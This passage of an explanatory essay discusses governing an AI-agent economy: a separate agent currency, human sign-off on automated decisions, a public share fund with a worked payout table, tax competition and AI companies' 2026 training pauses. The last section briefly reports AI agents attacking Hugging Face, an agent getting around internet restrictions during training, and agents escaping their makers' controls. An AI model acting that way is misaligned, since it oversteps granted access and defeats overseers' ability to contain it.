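| Intentional | Designers decide what may cross and how fast. A crash can spread, but more slowly | Researchers can watch a crash do no outside harm, but the market produces nothing for anyone else |

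Tomašev and colleagues think the world is drifting towards an unplanned market of AI agents that is closely connected to the human economy. They suggest that agents could instead use their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under certain rules. If the rules capped exchanges at $1 billion a day, a panic in a $100 billion agent market could move at most 1 per cent of its value into the human economy each day. Regulators would have time to respond, although investors could still lose their money.

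A barrier that contains shocks within the agent market can also block human influence on it. If people could spend only small amounts there, a change in what they wanted would hardly affect what the market produced. The safest design would probably let customers' orders and finished goods through easily while restricting debts and speculative money.

No single company can make such a design work, because the barrier's permeability depends on what everyone does. A trading firm that connected its agents directly to ordinary markets would gain an advantage over firms that respected the barrier, so governments would have to enforce it.

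Stock exchanges already do something similar. If American share prices fall by 7 per cent in a day, trading stops for 15 minutes, as it did four times in March 2020. The pause takes effect even if nobody understands what the trading programs are doing, and it gives people time to find out.

### What a signature is worth

Other laws reserve particular decisions for people. In September 2026 California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. Delaware has shown interest in AI managers, but it does not license nonhuman entities as doctors or nurses, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

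Andon Market would probably satisfy a rule like California's, since Luna only recommended dismissing an employee who had been late. The people who made the decision knew about the lateness and could have rejected the recommendation. But if a manager gets 100 such recommendations a week and needs half an hour to read each file properly, reviewing them all would take 50 hours, and a manager with other work will sign many of them unread.

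Poland tried a system like this in its job centres from 2014. A program sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different kinds of help, and clerks could change the result. Clerks did this in about 0.6 per cent of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Some may have agreed with the program, but the clerks also had little time and worried about what their supervisors would say.

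A signature lets people direct a decision only if the signer can refuse and has some way of telling when to. The signer doesn't always need expert knowledge. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique, but she knows whether she wants the operation and can later tell whether her knee works. Similarly, the owner of an automated battery company could direct it by choosing its aims and checking the results. Her signature would give her little control if the program chose the aims, or if the results took ten years to appear.

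Making people liable for the bad decisions they sign off on would give them a reason to demand better explanations or more time. It could also lead companies to pay people well to take the blame.

Outside audits could help people who can't judge automated systems themselves, if the law requiring the audits is hard to avoid. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to publish an independent check for bias each year. When researchers examined 391 employers' websites, they found only 18 audits. They couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only software that plays a large part in the decision, and employers themselves judge whether theirs does.

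### An equal share of the machines

If wages fell, people would need another income to keep their influence as customers. Chace doubts that a universal basic income would suffice, because a single mother with a disabled child needs more than a young person starting out, and because he thinks an economy rich enough to automate everything should provide more than the basics. He thinks public ownership of the machines would work badly. He also considers heavy taxes on the machines' owners, who he thinks might accept them because their assets would be useless without customers. The owners would have less reason to accept such taxes if firms could keep selling to one another.

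Taxing computing power alone would not raise much today. A 10 per cent tax on the $725 billion that four technology companies planned to invest in 2026 would come to about $210 for each American. A public fund that owned shares in every company could pay much more:

payment per person = output × capital's share of income × fund's share of capital / population

The table assumes that the fund owns a fifth of all American capital. It starts with annual output of $32 trillion, a population of 340 million and capital receiving 45 per cent of income. It leaves out taxes and the cost of replacing worn-out machines.

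| Economy | Capital's share of income | Payment if the fund pays out everything | If it reinvests half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 45 per cent | $8,500 a year | $4,200 |
| Fully automated, same output | 95 per cent | $17,900 | $8,900 |
| Fully automated, five times the output | 95 per cent | $89,400 | $44,700 |

An equal stake would be a useful supplement now and a good income after an industrial explosion, but it would not be enough for most people in an economy that had automated without growing. It would also exclude foreigners. If the fund shared today's payment among everyone on Earth, each person would get about $350.

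The government would not need to buy the shares. If every company gave the fund new shares each year equal to 1 per cent of those already issued, the fund would own a fifth of each company after about 22 years. Sweden set up funds in 1984 that used a tax on profits to buy shares for workers, but a later government abolished them. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000.

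The form of the stake affects who directs the companies. Cash gives people influence only as customers. Owning shares also gives them votes, but poor households may have to sell their shares. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to people who went on to control the companies. If a public fund holds the shares, citizens can't sell them individually, and the fund votes as one large owner, as Norway's does at thousands of companies. The fund's directors would then hold enormous power, so citizens would have to be able to replace them.

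### Could such measures survive competition?

A country that taxed its automated companies might fall behind one that didn't. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size, and companies in both earn 20 per cent a year and reinvest all their after-tax profit. If one country taxes a fifth of the profit and the other taxes none, the first economy grows by 16 per cent a year and the second by 20. After 25 years, the first is 41 times its original size and the second is 95 times. Citizens of the first country would be rich, but they might worry about a neighbour with more than twice as much to spend on weapons.

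Some taxes would slow growth less. Estonia taxes company profits only when they leave the company, so a firm that reinvests everything pays nothing. But Pueyo's ownerless companies would also reinvest everything, so they would never pay the tax. A tax collected in new shares, held by a public fund, would take no cash from companies and still give the public a claim on their growth, though investors would prefer a country that didn't dilute their holdings.

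To limit tax competition, more than 135 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for large multinational companies, but in January 2026 they largely exempted American companies after pressure from the US government.

Delaware's bill stems partly from the same kind of competition. According to Fasken's article, company fees and taxes bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Texas and Nevada have been luring companies away. The billionaire Mark Cuban has urged governors to let AI agents set up companies, saying, "First to market makes a killing" (TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*).

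Rules are easier to enforce on things that can't move. A company can change its legal home by filing papers, but a data centre needs land and a grid connection. A company can't avoid Texas's pause on data-centre connections, for example, by registering in Nevada. Countries can also set conditions for selling to their residents, wherever the seller comes from, which works for as long as sellers need those customers.

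### Pauses and promises in 2026

Events in 2026 showed that people could still stop parts of AI development, at least for a few weeks. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved a release planned for October.

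These pauses cost money at a time of fierce competition, which counts against the idea that no company can slow down. But the companies chose when to stop and when to resume. Their rivals also kept going, and Anthropic and Google both announced new models within ten days of the 20 September incident. In February, Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

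On 29 September six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. President Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, and his administration had already set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The US and China agreed in September to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, but neither promised to slow down.

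Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, has taken a similar position on AI-run companies. When a radio programme asked him about AI agents that had escaped their makers' controls, he said the solution was "not putting brakes on our attempts to regulate it" (WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*). Patrick Callahan, who heads the state's subcommittee on the plan, compared the proposed trial to a fire code, which nobody scraps when a fire gets through a wall. But the trial would cover only companies that chose to join, whereas a fire code applies to every building. State legislators can take up the bill when they return in January 2027.
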